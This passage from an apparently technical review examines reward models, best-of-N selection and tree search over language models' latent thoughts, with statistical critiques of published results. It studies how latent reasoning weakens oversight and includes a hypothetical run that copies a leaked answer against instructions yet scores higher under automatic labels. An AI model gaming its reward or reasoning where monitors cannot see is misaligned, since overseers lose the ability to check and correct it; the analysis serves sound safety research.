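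Wang and colleagues used 10 completions per thought, and You and colleagues used 128. If a thought has an even chance of success, an estimate from 10 completions is typically off by 16 percentage points, and one from 128 by about 4. Wang and colleagues got their best result with the cruder rule common for text, which labels a thought positive if at least one completion succeeds. With 10 completions, a thought with a 10 percent chance of success gets a positive label 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

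*Latent Thought Credit* (2026) uses the same kind of averaging in reinforcement learning. It freezes a sampled thought, draws several answers from it, and treats their mean reward as the thought's value, because the reward from a single answer is a noisy estimate.

Du and colleagues draw five runs for most training problems, label each whole run by its final answer without using completions, and train a classifier to predict that label. The classifier is therefore an outcome reward model, although they also train versions that read only the early part of a run.

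The groups also differ in their loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The usual loss compares each prediction with its own label and ignores the other runs. You and colleagues use a contrastive loss, which compares all the runs on one problem at the same step:

p(n) = exp(r(n)) / sum over m of exp(r(m))

loss = − sum over n of y(n) · log p(n)

Suppose the labels after the first thought are 0.9 for run A, 0.8 for B and 0.3 for C, and the untrained scorer gives all three the same score. Each p is then one third. Training pushes A's score up by an amount proportional to 0.23 and B's by 0.13, and pushes C's down by 0.37. These pushes always add up to zero, so the scorer can reduce the loss only by ranking the runs, and raising all three scores equally because Maya's problem is easy has no effect. Under the usual loss, the scorer could do fairly well by giving high scores to every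 run on an easy problem.

When the time comes to choose, the program adds up a run's scores over its thoughts and keeps the run with the highest total.

### Why the scorer fits only one model

A coordinate in a hidden state has meaning only within the network that produced it. Two networks trained from different random starting weights can store the same fact in different directions, so a scorer trained on one network's vectors would not work on the other's.

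In both studies of Coconut, the scorer was a copy of the model, but it doesn't have to be. Du and colleagues trained a new two-layer transformer on Huginn's states, though they had to train a separate one for each model they tested. Further training of a model may also change its vectors enough to make its scorer unreliable.

*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (Williams and Tureci, 2026) describes an earlier method, LSRL, that avoids this restriction. LSRL decodes each of Huginn's intermediate states into text and has GPT-4.1 nano, a small general-purpose model, grade the result. The reported gain on GSM8K was 4.27 percent. An outside grader can work with any model, but it can grade only what the decoding preserves, and calling it for every state is expensive.

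### What the scorers gained

All three groups tested on GSM8K.

| Study | Model | Runs per problem | One run (%) | Majority vote (%) | Run chosen by the scorer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Coconut on GPT-2 | 16 | 31.08 | 32.15 | 33.36 |
| You and colleagues | Coconut on GPT-2 | 8 or 32 | 28.9 (untrained scorer) | 33.6 | 35.4 |
| Du and colleagues | Huginn, 3.5 billion parameters | 20 | 32.6 | 33.3 | 38.5 |

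In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, at least one of the 16 runs was correct on 42.61 percent of problems, so a perfect scorer would have reached that accuracy. The actual scorer gained 2.28 of the 11.53 percentage points available, about a fifth. Ranking the runs by the probability of their answers gained almost nothing.

Voting did little better because the most common wrong answer appeared an average of 8.02 times in 16 runs, and the right answer only 4.95 times. These averages include problems that the model never solves, where no selector can help. Converted to counts, the percentages show that 562 of the 1,319 problems had at least one right answer among the 16 runs, and voting got 424 of them. On the other 138, the right answer appeared but lost the vote. The scorer got 440 problems right, 16 more than voting.

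You et al. did somewhat better and tested which parts of their method mattered. They report eight runs for this test in the text but 32 in the table's caption.

| Scorer | GSM8K (%) | GSM-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 35.4 | 7.8 |
| Usual loss in place of the contrastive one | 33.5 | 7.4 |
| Thoughts labeled only by the run's final answer | 30.7 | 6.0 |
| Untrained scoring head | 28.9 | 5.8 |
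| Majority vote | 33.6 | 6.1 |

On GSM8K, the scorer had no advantage over voting without the contrastive loss. Without the completions, it did worse than voting.

A developer would compare this method with plain Coconut, which needs only one run and no noise. Plain Coconut solved 34.0 percent of GSM8K in another test by You and colleagues. An untrained scoring head, which chooses more or less at random, solved 28.9 percent. This suggests that dropout lowers accuracy by about five points. Most of the trained scorer's 6.5-point lead over the untrained one therefore makes up for that loss, and only 1.4 points are a gain over plain Coconut. With four runs, the scorer reached 34.5 percent, half a point above plain Coconut, although coverage was 46.7 percent.

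Huginn starts from a random state by default, so its 32.6 percent for a single run is its normal performance. The full 5.9-point gain that Du and colleagues achieved is therefore an improvement over the unmodified model.

### Sampling error on 1,319 problems

With accuracy near one third, the standard error of a score on 1,319 problems is 1.3 points, which gives a 95 percent margin of about 2.5 points. That margin is wider than it should be for comparing two methods on the same problems, because they usually get most of the same ones right and the comparison depends only on the problems where they disagree. If only one method solves b problems and only the other solves c, the standard error of the difference in problems solved is approximately the square root of b + c.

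None of the groups reports how many problems each method solved that the other missed. If two methods differed in this way on a tenth of the problems, or 132, the standard error of the gap between their totals would be 11.5 problems. The 16-problem gap between the scorer and voting in the study by Wang and colleagues would then be 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Wang and colleagues also trained three scorers and tried five sample sizes above one, and 33.36% was the best of those 15 results.

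The 1.8-point gain over voting that You and colleagues report is about 24 problems, or 2.1 standard errors on the same assumption. That is suggestive, but it would shrink to 1.7 standard errors if the methods disagreed on 15 percent of the problems. They averaged their main results over three runs, which reduces the randomness from dropout but not from the choice of test problems. Du and colleagues beat voting by 5.2 points, or about 69 problems, which is well outside the error even if the methods disagreed on a fifth of the test.

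### Telling hard problems from bad runs

Du and colleagues also report their classifier's ROC-AUC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct run higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Test set | ROC-AUC | One run (%) | Majority vote (%) | With the scorer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 0.987 | 51.7 | 51.1 | 53.8 |
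| GSM8K | 0.884 | 32.6 | 33.3 | 38.5 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.807 | 27.8 | 28.8 | 29.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.671 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 51.7 |

The near-perfect figure on SVAMP comes with a gain of only 2.1 points. This is possible because the measure pools runs from different problems, while best-of-N compares only runs on the same problem.

Suppose a model gets an easy problem right in nine of ten runs and a hard one right in one of ten. A scorer that gives 0.9 to every run on the easy problem and 0.1 to every run on the hard one doesn't distinguish between runs on the same problem. Pairing each of the 10 right runs with each of the 10 wrong runs gives 100 pairs. The right run scores higher in the 81 pairs that match a right run on the easy problem with a wrong run on the hard one, and lower in one pair. The other 18 pairs are ties between runs on the same problem,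 which count half. The ROC-AUC is therefore 0.90, yet best-of-N with this scorer would choose at random.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the general rule:

AUC(pooled) = λ · AUC(within problems) + (1 − λ) · AUC(between problems)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same problem. A scorer that uses only the question gets exactly one half on those pairs, however well it does on the pooled measure.

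λ can be tiny in practice. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested measures of language models' certainty about their tokens, and on average 99.05 percent of the pairs came from different questions. One measure, the gap between the scores of competing tokens, had a pooled AUC of 0.799. Its AUC was 0.801 for pairs from different questions but only 0.583 for pairs from the same question.

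This problem is severe on SVAMP. Du and colleagues report that, at Huginn's usual 32 loops, the sampled answers were all right on 486 of the 1,000 problems, all wrong on 454, and mixed on only 60. A scorer that used only how often Huginn solves each problem would get a ROC-AUC of about 0.998, so the classifier's reported 0.987 is no evidence that it can rank runs on the same problem.

The accuracy results show that the scorer picked well when it had a choice. Huginn's single-run accuracy in this test was 51.7 percent. Subtracting the 486 problems it always solves leaves about 31 right answers on the 60 mixed problems, as expected from choosing at random. With the scorer, accuracy was 53.9 percent, which leaves about 53 of the 60. The overall gain was small because few problems were mixed. With 16 loops, the same subtraction gives about 123 right choices on 136 mixed problems.

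Wang and colleagues' outcome reward model seems to have learned mainly how difficult problems are. In a test that pooled runs from different problems, it correctly classified 76 percent of right runs and 73 percent of wrong ones, far better than guessing. But when it chose among 16 runs on the same problem, its accuracy was only 32.37 percent, about the same as voting.

### Why the results differ

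Wang and colleagues attribute the scorer's difficulty to the latent thoughts themselves. They measured how evenly Coconut's vectors spread over the available directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Thoughts labeled correct scored 0.0134 and incorrect ones 0.0130, so both kinds are concentrated in the same few directions. A measure of how each vector's magnitude is distributed across its coordinates gave 0.21 for correct thoughts and 0.22 for incorrect ones. The paths from one thought to the next also had nearly the same shape, and a two-dimensional map showed the two kinds thoroughly mixed. Wang and colleagues base their proposal to change Coconut's training on these measurements.

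This diagnosis is weaker than it sounds. Two clouds of points can have the same shape and spread but lie in different places, so a classifier could still separate them easily. The measurements also pool thoughts from different problems, so differences between problems could hide a consistent difference between runs on the same problem. You et al. also got better results from a Coconut model of the same size by changing how they trained the scorer.

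The training data may explain part of this. Wang et al. drew five runs for each training problem and then removed runs that repeated an answer, which left an average of 1.32 per problem. At most a third of the problems had more than one run left, so the data seldom included both a good and a bad attempt at the same problem. You et al. drew eight runs per problem and kept only the problems with both right and wrong runs, so their scorer trained only on the kind of choice that best-of-N requires.

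*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) supports comparing candidate solutions when scoring them. Its scorer uses the internal states of all the candidates together to score each one. It estimated correctness more accurately than strong alternatives did, which improved selection. The contrastive scorer for Coconut compares runs only during training and afterward scores each one alone.

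Text scorers trained on automatic labels also failed to beat majority voting in tests by Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba, so weak scorers aren't unique to vectors. Neither study of Coconut trained a scorer on GPT-2's written reasoning with the same labels, so we don't know how much of the shortfall comes from the vectors.

Coconut's scorer receives six vectors before the model writes any of its answer, whereas Du and colleagues' classifier receives Huginn's internal states averaged over every token of its response, including the tokens that state the answer. On GSM8K, the classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.742 using states from only the first ten tokens and 0.884 using states from all of them. A scorer given the response as text might have found much of the same signal, but the study didn't include one.

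*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) paired a right and a wrong response to the same question and trained a probe on the model's hidden states over the first 48 tokens. The probe picked the right response in 71 percent of 237 pairs. A simple program that used only which words appeared in those tokens was right in 76 percent. In 78 percent of the pairs, the right response stated its final answer later than the wrong one, so the probe and the program may both have detected little more than how quickly the model settled on an answer.

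Du and colleagues' scorers also transferred between subjects. One trained on CommonsenseQA improved Huginn's accuracy in mathematics, and a single scorer trained on all the subjects did about as well as the specialized ones. A scorer that had only memorized facts about arithmetic couldn't transfer this way. The scorers may have learned a general sign that Huginn has settled on an answer, since correct runs tend to converge. If so, they would also favor a run that settled confidently on a bad plan.

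They found larger gains when they treated the layers of ordinary language models as a chain of thoughts. Llama-2-7B improved from 22.3 to 38.9 percent on GSM8K, where voting reached 27.5 percent. Qwen-3-4B improved from 55.2 to 61.9 percent on a harder set, where voting reached 55.5 percent. These models write ordinary text, and the runs differed because each prompt included a different worked example. The results show that a scorer can learn from internal states, but they don't show that it can judge reasoning that never reaches the text.

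### Rewarding every loop without a scorer

Williams and Tureci use internal states in training without learning a scorer at all. Their method, RLTT (Reward Latent Thought Trajectories), applies to looped models such as Ouro, which can produce a set of token probabilities after every loop. Ordinary GRPO takes the probabilities from the last loop and makes the tokens of successful runs more likely. RLTT replaces the log-probability of each token with a weighted sum over all T loops:

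ω(1) · log P₁(token) + … + ω(T) · log P_T(token)

The weights ω add up to one. In the main experiments, they come from Ouro's estimate of how likely it is to stop after each loop. Suppose the probability of "28" in Maya's problem is 0.2 after one loop, 0.6 after two and 0.95 after the last. GRPO can raise the 0.95 only slightly, and it affects the earlier probabilities only indirectly. RLTT also raises the 0.2 and the 0.6 directly, so the model learns to find the answer in fewer loops.

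The 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro averaged 42.5 percent accuracy on five mathematics test sets after GRPO and 51.2 percent after RLTT. The smaller model averaged 41.7 percent after GRPO and 46.0 percent after RLTT. Training used only mathematics, but scores on science, general knowledge and coding rose too.

Some of this advantage comes from shorter responses under a tight token limit. Every response was limited to 3,072 tokens or fewer, and the untrained 2.6-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 rises from 38.4 to 79.6 percent when the limit goes from 1,024 to 4,096. On GPQA, the multiple-choice science set, RLTT scored 38.4 percent and the GRPO model scored 19.7 percent. The GRPO score is below random guessing among four options, which suggests that many responses were cut off. Williams and Tureci agree that efficiency is the main benefit, though RLTT still led on MATH-500 at the longest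 limit they tried.

An overseer can't use RLTT to find which loop went wrong, because every loop in a successful run gets credit for the final tokens, even if it contained a mistake that a later loop corrected. The shorter responses also leave less text to read, so accuracy could improve while oversight gets worse.

### How far selection moves the model

Best-of-N changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of that change. For each run that selection might return, it takes the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made that run, and then averages over the selected runs. For best-of-N there is a simple limit:

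KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

With 16 runs, this comes to 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

The limit follows from giving each run a rank u, the share of possible runs that score below it. A single random run's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N runs has a rank below u only if all N do, which happens with probability uᴺ, so its density is N · uᴺ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(N · uᴺ⁻¹) under this density, which is ln N − (N − 1)/N. Ties between runs make the divergence smaller.

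Picking the best of N runs can make any kind of run at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample. If one run in a thousand copies a leaked answer, at most 1.6 percent of the runs selected by best-of-16 will copy it, even if the scorer ranks copying highest. Training a model on the same scores has no such limit.

Selected text runs are compared with the model's ordinary sampled output, which is usually what developers have tested, but selected Coconut runs are compared with the noisy sampler's output. Without noise, Coconut follows a single trajectory for a given prompt, and a sampler that adds Gaussian noise has essentially no chance of reproducing it exactly. The selected runs' divergence from the original model is therefore infinite when measured over the latent vectors, so the limit of 1.84 nats does not assure that they behave like the model a developer tested without noise.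 The drop of about five points under dropout shows that the sampler can differ noticeably from the original model even before selection. A developer could instead compare the two systems' final answers or actions, where the divergence can be finite.

### When a higher score means a worse run

A small divergence doesn't make selection safe if the scorer is wrong. Selecting for a high score also selects for scoring errors that raise it, and these errors become more extreme as the number of runs to choose from grows. Researchers call this over-optimization.

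In the simplest model, a run's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The highest of 16 scores is then, on average, about 2.5 of these standard deviations above the mean. Half of that gain is real quality and half is error, so sampling more runs still improves the quality of the chosen run, but on average only by half as much as its score rises.

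Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose noise pushes 1 percent of runs into states unlike anything in the scorer's training, and the scorer gives those runs its highest scores even though their answers are wrong. Best-of-16 would return one of them 15 percent of the time, and best-of-256 would do so 92 percent of the time. As the developer added runs, accuracy would rise at first and then collapse.

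To limit this, Du and colleagues recommend accepting each run with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the run's score. They guarantee that accuracy stays within √(4ε/β) of what a perfect scorer would achieve under the same rule, where ε is the scorer's largest error on any run. With β at 0.1, keeping the loss below 10 percentage points would require every score to be within 0.00025 of the truth. They argue that a high ROC-AUC implies a small ε, but ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the scores themselves are far from the truth.

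The experiments contain no clear case of over-optimization in latent reasoning. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the best scorer's accuracy fell from 33.36 to 32.83 percent between 16 and 32 runs while coverage kept rising. Over-optimization would produce this pattern, but the drop is only seven problems. The study by You and colleagues found steady improvement with more runs. Du and colleagues still beat the base model with β as low as 0.001, which is close to always taking the top score. None of these tests used enough runs to expose an error that occurs once in a thousand.

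### A test on problems with mixed results

A better experiment would use only problems on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because only these show whether a scorer can rank runs. With 2,500 such problems, the standard error of the share of correct choices would be at most one percentage point. Researchers would train a text version and a latent version of the same base model and adjust the sampling until random choices were equally accurate for both. They would then train two scorers for each version, one with the usual loss and one with the contrastive loss, using the same number of completions per step. As a check, they would also test a scorer that sees only the question, which should do no better than chance.

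If the contrastive scorer did as well on vectors as on text, the weak results so far would come from how researchers trained their scorers, not from continuous thoughts themselves. If it lagged on vectors even with plentiful labels, Wang and colleagues' explanation would look stronger. They could test that explanation directly by retraining Coconut to separate good thoughts from bad ones and repeating the comparison.

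Looped models need a different control, because they produce states and text in the same run. One scorer should read only the text and another only the states, at several points before the answer appears. Researchers could credit the scorer with reading latent reasoning only if the states provided useful information that the text lacked. Finally, they should raise the number of runs into the thousands and plot the score against true accuracy. If the score kept climbing after accuracy started to fall, the plot would show how many runs a developer could safely choose from.

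## Whether tree search can branch and prune over latent thoughts

Tree search scores and prunes unfinished runs. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it can also return to an earlier branch when a later one fails. Searching over latent thoughts in this way requires continuations that really differ, an estimate of how promising each unfinished run is, and a way to restore an earlier state.

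An overseer could use the same abilities to stop a bad plan before the model completes it. But the experiments measure only accuracy on arithmetic and logic puzzles, so they don't show whether an overseer could catch misconduct this way.

### What a latent model gives a search program

Restoring an earlier state is easy. A thought in the GPT-2 version of Coconut is a vector of 768 numbers, so a run of six thoughts takes about nine kilobytes. The program can reload these vectors exactly and continue from any of them. If dropout is on, the program should also save the network's cached results, because recomputing them with different units switched off would change them slightly.

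Getting continuations that differ is harder. Adding noise can produce any number of new vectors, but they won't necessarily lead to different next steps. *Deep Thinking by Markov Chain of Continuous Thoughts* (2025) trains a model to predict a distribution with several separate peaks, because a math problem usually has more than one plausible next step. Each peak could serve as a branch, and so could each entry in a vocabulary of learned codes.

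*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) divides the models that estimate how promising a branch is into reward models, which rate a single step, and value models, which rate the whole partial trace. The latent reward model that You et al. trained is closer to a value model, since it learns how often runs from a given thought succeed.

### Beam search with a latent scorer

You et al. used this scorer to guide beam search, with dropout creating the branches. For a budget of N runs, the search keeps √N partial runs. With N = 16, it keeps four, extends each with four noisy next thoughts, adds each new thought's score to its run's total, and keeps the four runs with the highest totals. After the last thought, the model writes its answer from the run with the highest total.

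On GSM8K and the easier MultiArith, beam search did about as well as best-of-N with the same budget, and both beat majority voting. On GSM-Hard, beam search did worse than best-of-N. You et al. suggest that noise in the early scores made beam search prune good runs too soon.

A single bad score can do this. Suppose the program samples three first thoughts for Maya's problem, and only thought A can lead to 28. The scores below are invented.

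| First thought | Score after one thought | After two | After three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (leads to 28) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.10 |
| B (leads to 26) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| C (leads to 32) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Best-of-3 finishes all three runs and returns A. A beam search that keeps two runs drops A after the first thought, and further work on B and C will never produce 28.

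Beam search also has to act on early comparisons, which are generally less reliable than the later ones best-of-N can wait for. Suppose a right run outscores a wrong one by an average of one unit per thought, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. After one thought, the wrong run is ahead 24 percent of the time. After six, the average gap is six times as large but the typical error in it is only √6 times as large, so the wrong run is ahead 4 percent of the time.

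You et al. did not test this explanation separately, and other causes may have contributed. They trained the scorer on GSM8K, so the larger numbers in GSM-Hard may have made its scores unreliable at every step. This beam search also keeps at most four first thoughts past the first round, whereas best-of-16 completes 16 runs with different first thoughts. The evidence is also weak, because best-of-8 solved only 7.8 percent of GSM-Hard, and a gap of half a percentage point would be about seven problems.

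Pruning saves little computation when runs are this short. Coconut takes about 0.05 seconds per question on one Nvidia H100, compared with 0.4 seconds for written reasoning, and the beam search computes about as many thoughts as best-of-N. Stopping early would save more with a model that thought for thousands of steps.

### Going back to an abandoned branch

In the example, B and C have fallen to 0.20 and 0.25 after the second thought, below the 0.40 A had when the program dropped it. A search that had saved A could return to it, and saving it would take almost no resources.

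But the program would need scores it can compare across steps, which the contrastive loss doesn't provide. That loss compares runs only at the same step, so adding 5 to every run's score at the second thought would leave the loss unchanged. A score of 0.40 after one thought may therefore be better or worse than 0.25 after two. The usual loss ties each score to a chance of success, which would allow the comparison, but it produced a weaker selector in tests by You and colleagues.

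Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) decides where to return by keeping statistics on each branch. In a common version, the program walks down the tree and at each fork takes the branch with the highest value of

Q + c · √(ln N / n)

Here Q is the branch's average value so far, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to the fork, and c sets how strongly to favor rarely visited branches. At the end of the path, the program adds a new node, estimates its value and uses that estimate to update the averages along the path.

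DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero already runs tree search over latent states. *TransZero* (2025) explains that the nodes in MuZero's tree are vectors, the edges are actions, and a value estimate means the program needn't play every game to the end. In chess, those actions are a finite list of moves, so the program can return to a move and count its visits. Coconut has no such list. If the search draws a fresh noisy thought on every visit, it never visits the same one twice, and the counts can't guide it. The search would have to limit the number of children at each node or use learned codes as the moves.

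*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) addresses a milder form of this problem in text, where separate branches can contain closely related reasoning. Its method gives related decisions a shared, learned "pseudo-count" instead of separate visit counts. This improved on strong MCTS baselines in search tasks and in mathematics with tools. Pseudo-counts might also group nearby vectors into one branch. But the method still branches over text, and no one seems to have published a test of MCTS over a language model's latent thoughts.

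### How one vector can hold several paths

If the network searched internally, an external program might not need to create branches. Hao and colleagues attribute a breadth-first search of this kind to Coconut.

Gozeten and colleagues show how such a search can work with their method, CoT2. In one task, the model puts a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a list so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For the numbers 2, 1 and 4, a written chain might go through the partial sums −2 and −3 to reach the answer, 1. CoT2 keeps all the partial sums instead:

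z(1) = [e(2) + e(−2)] / 2

z(2) = [e(3) + e(1) + e(−1) + e(−3)] / 4

Each e is the embedding of one partial sum. If these embeddings point in different enough directions, the network can detect each one in the mixture, then add and subtract the next number for all the partial sums at once. It chooses among the paths only at the last step.

A latent vector needs enough dimensions to hold several paths at once. Gozeten and colleagues trained small models on lists of four numbers, which have 16 possible sign patterns, and varied how many paths the training targets combined.

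| Paths combined | Accuracy with 16-number vectors (%) | With 24 numbers (%) | With 32 numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 70.4 | 84.9 |
| 4 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 99.0 |
| 8 | 67.4 | 95.8 | 99.1 |
| 16 | 55.3 | 96.6 | 98.9 |

With the smallest vectors, combining all 16 paths worked no better than following one. According to their theory, the vector must, in the worst case, grow almost in proportion to the number of paths. Longer problems can have exponentially many paths, so the network would eventually have to merge or drop some.

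CoT2 learned to combine paths because a search algorithm supplied them as training targets. Coconut's training includes no such targets, and newer tests cast doubt on whether it searches. Aswal and colleagues removed all of Coconut's latent thoughts on ProsQA, the logic puzzle on which the breadth-first search interpretation was based, and accuracy fell only from 98.0 to 97.8 percent. On GSM8K, removing them cut accuracy from 35.7 to 7.7 percent, so the model did depend on its thoughts there. But translating those thoughts into words rarely showed several intermediate results at once.

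Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) likewise found in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* that Coconut can solve ProsQA without latent thoughts. The option that seemed to lead its search was its final answer. They cite a concurrent study that may explain the conflicting results. In that study, models searched in parallel on ProsQA when trained from scratch to reason in vectors, but not when fine-tuned to do so.

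### A model that does search internally

*Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence for an internal search. Cheng and Zhang extended ProsQA, in which the model reads statements such as "A is B" and "B is C" and decides which of two candidates follows from a starting point. They trained five versions of a four-layer network from scratch on chains of three to six links, then tested them on chains of seven to twelve. One version answered directly, one wrote out a proof, and one received six identical filler tokens. The other two computed six latent thoughts and learned only from the question and the final answer.

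One of the latent versions, Bottleneck-latent, can read the question while computing its six thought vectors but must write the answer from those vectors alone. This forces the result of the reasoning through the thoughts. The vectors contain 1,536 continuous numbers in total, and the same question always produces the same ones, so the bottleneck restores none of the variety, probabilities or lists of options that token sampling provides.

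Both latent versions were almost perfect on chains of the length they were trained on and the most accurate on longer ones, with Bottleneck-latent slightly ahead. The version that wrote proofs did worst on the longer chains. It had learned to pick its first step partly by counting the links into and out of each option, a shortcut that worked well enough in training.

To test whether Bottleneck-latent was searching, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of questions that had opposite answers but differed only in two links at a chosen depth in the chain. They replaced one thought with the corresponding thought from the paired question, recomputed the later thoughts and checked whether the answer reversed. Replacing an early thought could reverse the answer when the questions differed near the start of the chain, but when they differed deeper in the chain, only replacing a later thought had an effect.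 This is what one would expect if the model were working forward along the chain.

They also found a small circuit that performs most of this computation. It consists of 8 of the 20 components they examined, which included attention heads. One attention head finds statements that begin with something the model has already reached and retrieves what they lead to. Other parts of the network add the result to the next thought. On chains of seven to twelve links, the circuit alone made the same choice as the full model in 90.9 percent of cases, compared with 55.8 percent for random sets of eight components.

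Cheng and Zhang call the search "soft" because a thought can cover more than one link. Six thoughts can handle a chain of twelve links, and accuracy held up with five or seven thoughts. They caution that the results come from small models and an artificial task. The task also requires little judgment, since a model can solve it by following every link without choosing which paths to explore further.

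### Why an outside scorer can't remove one path

Even if a latent thought contains several paths, a scorer gives the whole vector one number. For example, the CoT2 thought combines 2 and −2, but only −2 leads to the best answer. Scoring each path separately, a good scorer might give −2 a score of 0.9 and 2 a score of 0.1. If it averages the two, the combined thought gets 0.5, the same score as a thought with two mediocre paths. The search must keep or drop both paths together because they share one vector.

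CoT2 offers a partial solution because it computes an explicit weight for every partial sum. A program could set the weight of 2 to zero and continue with −2 alone. But it couldn't separate paths that reach the same sum. With the numbers 1 and 1, for example, both +1 −1 and −1 +1 reach zero, and the weight on zero doesn't show which route the model took. This would matter to an overseer if one route were acceptable and the other weren't.

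Coconut has no such weights. To delete one path, an investigator would have to find the direction that represents it and check that removing that direction left the other paths intact. Cheng and Zhang redirected a search by replacing whole thoughts, and they could prepare the replacements only because they knew every link in the puzzle.

A search inside a vector also leaves no list of rejected branches. When a program searches over text, an overseer can see that a model considered copying a leaked answer, even if the search later dropped that branch.

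### Moving a thought uphill

Another approach improves one line of thought step by step instead of branching. LatentSeek, which Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, introduced, applies this to ordinary text models. The model first writes a solution, and the program saves the hidden state behind each token in an opening portion of it, such as the first 20 percent. The model then grades its own solution with a reward R between −1 and 0, and the program adjusts each saved state:

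z(t) ← z(t) + η · R · (gradient of log p(x(t) | z(t)))

Here x(t) is the token the model wrote from state z(t), and η sets the step size. A poor grade pushes the state away from the token it produced. The program turns the adjusted states back into tokens, lets the model finish the solution and grades it again. It repeats this, without changing the model's weights, until the grade is high enough or it reaches a limit, typically ten rounds.

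Averaged over five models, LatentSeek raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.4 to 83.3 percent with one prompt, while best-of-N reached 80.5 percent. With a second prompt, which asked for answers in JSON, LatentSeek raised accuracy from 61.6 to 77.2 percent. Part of that larger gain probably came from fixing the format. Without LatentSeek, the smallest model scored 68.1 percent with the first prompt but only 15.3 percent with the JSON prompt. LatentSeek raised its JSON score to 44.2 percent.

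Accuracy depended on the grades. Adding random noise to the states once, without grading, gave an accuracy of 72.2 percent or less with the first prompt. When Li and colleagues replaced the grades in the JSON test with a constant −1, accuracy fell from 77.2 to 63.0 percent. Replacing the self-grades with an answer key raised average GSM8K accuracy across both prompts from 80.2 to 90.2 percent. The latter figure is closer to a measure of coverage than of selection, because the program could keep trying until it found the right answer.

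LatentSeek keeps a discrete bottleneck because the model continues from the decoded tokens and the grader reads text. An overseer could therefore use a text-based monitor as the grader. But the text can become garbled even when the solution reaches the right answer, with phrases such as "total downloads of downloads". One likely reason is that the method adjusts each state independently, so neighboring words no longer have to fit together. A monitor that relies on clear writing would become less reliable as the search progressed.

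Repeated adjustment also lacks best-of-N's built-in limit on how far selection can shift a model's behavior. LatentSeek can push a latent state to one the model would almost never reach by itself. If a developer applied the same method to Coconut with a latent scorer, it could push states directly toward ones the scorer mistakenly rates highly, and there would be no text to reveal this.

### Telling noisy scores from missing branches

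The beam search result on GSM-Hard could come from noisy scores, too few useful branches, or both. Researchers could test this by replacing the scorer with a direct estimate, finishing each partial run 128 times and counting the correct answers. This would take too much compute for ordinary use and require an answer key, but it would remove most of the noise from the scores. If beam search then matched or beat best-of-N, a better scorer would fix the problem. If it still lagged, the noisy thoughts were probably not providing good alternatives. Running the same test on a text version of the model would show how much of the problem is specific to vectors. Researchers could also test whether backtracking helps by saving abandoned branches and making scores comparable across steps.

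A test of internal search should remove a single path instead of replacing a whole thought. Researchers could train a model like Bottleneck-latent on puzzles with two separate routes to the right answer, then look for the direction that represents each route. Deleting either direction should leave the answer unchanged, but deleting both should make the model fail. To test oversight, they could forbid one route in the instructions and add puzzles where that route is the only way to the answer. An overseer could claim to prune inside the vector if deleting the forbidden route's direction made the model fail on those puzzles but not on puzzles with a permitted route.

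## Whether people can check what a latent score rewards

To find out why written reasoning scored well, a person can read it and judge each line. When a reward model scores latent vectors instead, that person first has to find out what the vectors contain, and then whether the reasoning model used that content to reach its answer.

### Valid steps and steps that work

A human annotator who labels steps for a process reward model decides whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps. An automatic label measures only how often the model reaches the known answer from that step.

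Suppose Maya's problem comes with a note that gives the answer, 28, and an instruction to ignore the note. One run starts with "3 × 12 = 36". Another starts with "The note says 28, so I'll write working that ends there." If the model sometimes slips on the subtraction, seven of eight completions from the honest step might reach 28, while all eight from the copied step do. The automatic labels would be 0.88 and 1.00, and a scorer that learned them perfectly would rate the copied step higher. An annotator who had read the instruction would reject that step. Sampling more completions wouldn't fix the labels, because it would only give a more precise estimate of how often each step leads to 28. Automatic labels can also be low for a sound first step on a hard problem, if the model usually fails later.

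A developer can't compute these labels without knowing the right answer, and there is usually no answer key for whether a summary of a contract is honest or a treatment plan is safe. A scorer trained on mathematics would still produce a number for a run on one of these tasks, but the number would reflect whatever predicted right answers in mathematics. The developer could use the most common answer or another model's verdict as the key, but then the labels would measure agreement with that substitute.

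Part of this loss already occurs with text, because many process reward models for text also learn from automatic labels. In Alibaba's tests, a scorer trained on automatic labels was much worse at finding the first wrong step than one trained on human labels. But developers working with text can pay annotators for better labels or test the scorer against the annotators' judgments. The latent reward models for Coconut and Huginn learned from final answers, and people could label the latent steps only after someone translated the vectors.

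### Turning a thought into words

Researchers have three main tools for checking what a latent score rewards. A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled examples to detect one property from a vector, such as whether the run copied an answer. The logit lens lists the words closest to a vector. A decoder is a separate network trained to generate text from the vector.

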